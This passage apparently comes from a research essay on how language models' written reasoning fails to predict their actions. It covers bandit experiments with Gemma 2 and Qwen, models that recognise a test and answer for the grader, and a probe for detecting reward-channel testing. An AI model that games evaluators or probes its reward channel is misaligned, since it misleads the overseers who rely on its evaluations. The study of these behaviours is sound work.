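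The bandit experiments show the same gap between what a model writes and what it does, in a setting where the correct answer is easier to check. Gemma 2 explained the right choice and then often made the greedy one. The Qwen model that earned rewards for matching UCB mentioned its own formula in 98 percent of its explanations, but it made arithmetic mistakes and sometimes ignored the formula. When it ignored the formula, it chose the greedy lever more than 86 percent of the time. A model's written plan to test a reward channel could be just as unreliable in predicting what it does next.

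Models may also tailor their reasoning to an audience. In examples that Højmark and colleagues selected, some models recognized that a choice between the user and the grader was a test and picked the answer they thought evaluators wanted. Partly for this reason, the researchers changed the models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt.

Evaluators could check whether a model deliberately tests its reward channel by offering it a pure probe, such as a false reading that lowers its score but shows whether altered readings reach the record. A model that only maximized its score on that step would have no reason to use the probe. If the model used it, evaluators could randomize the result and see whether its later behavior changed accordingly.
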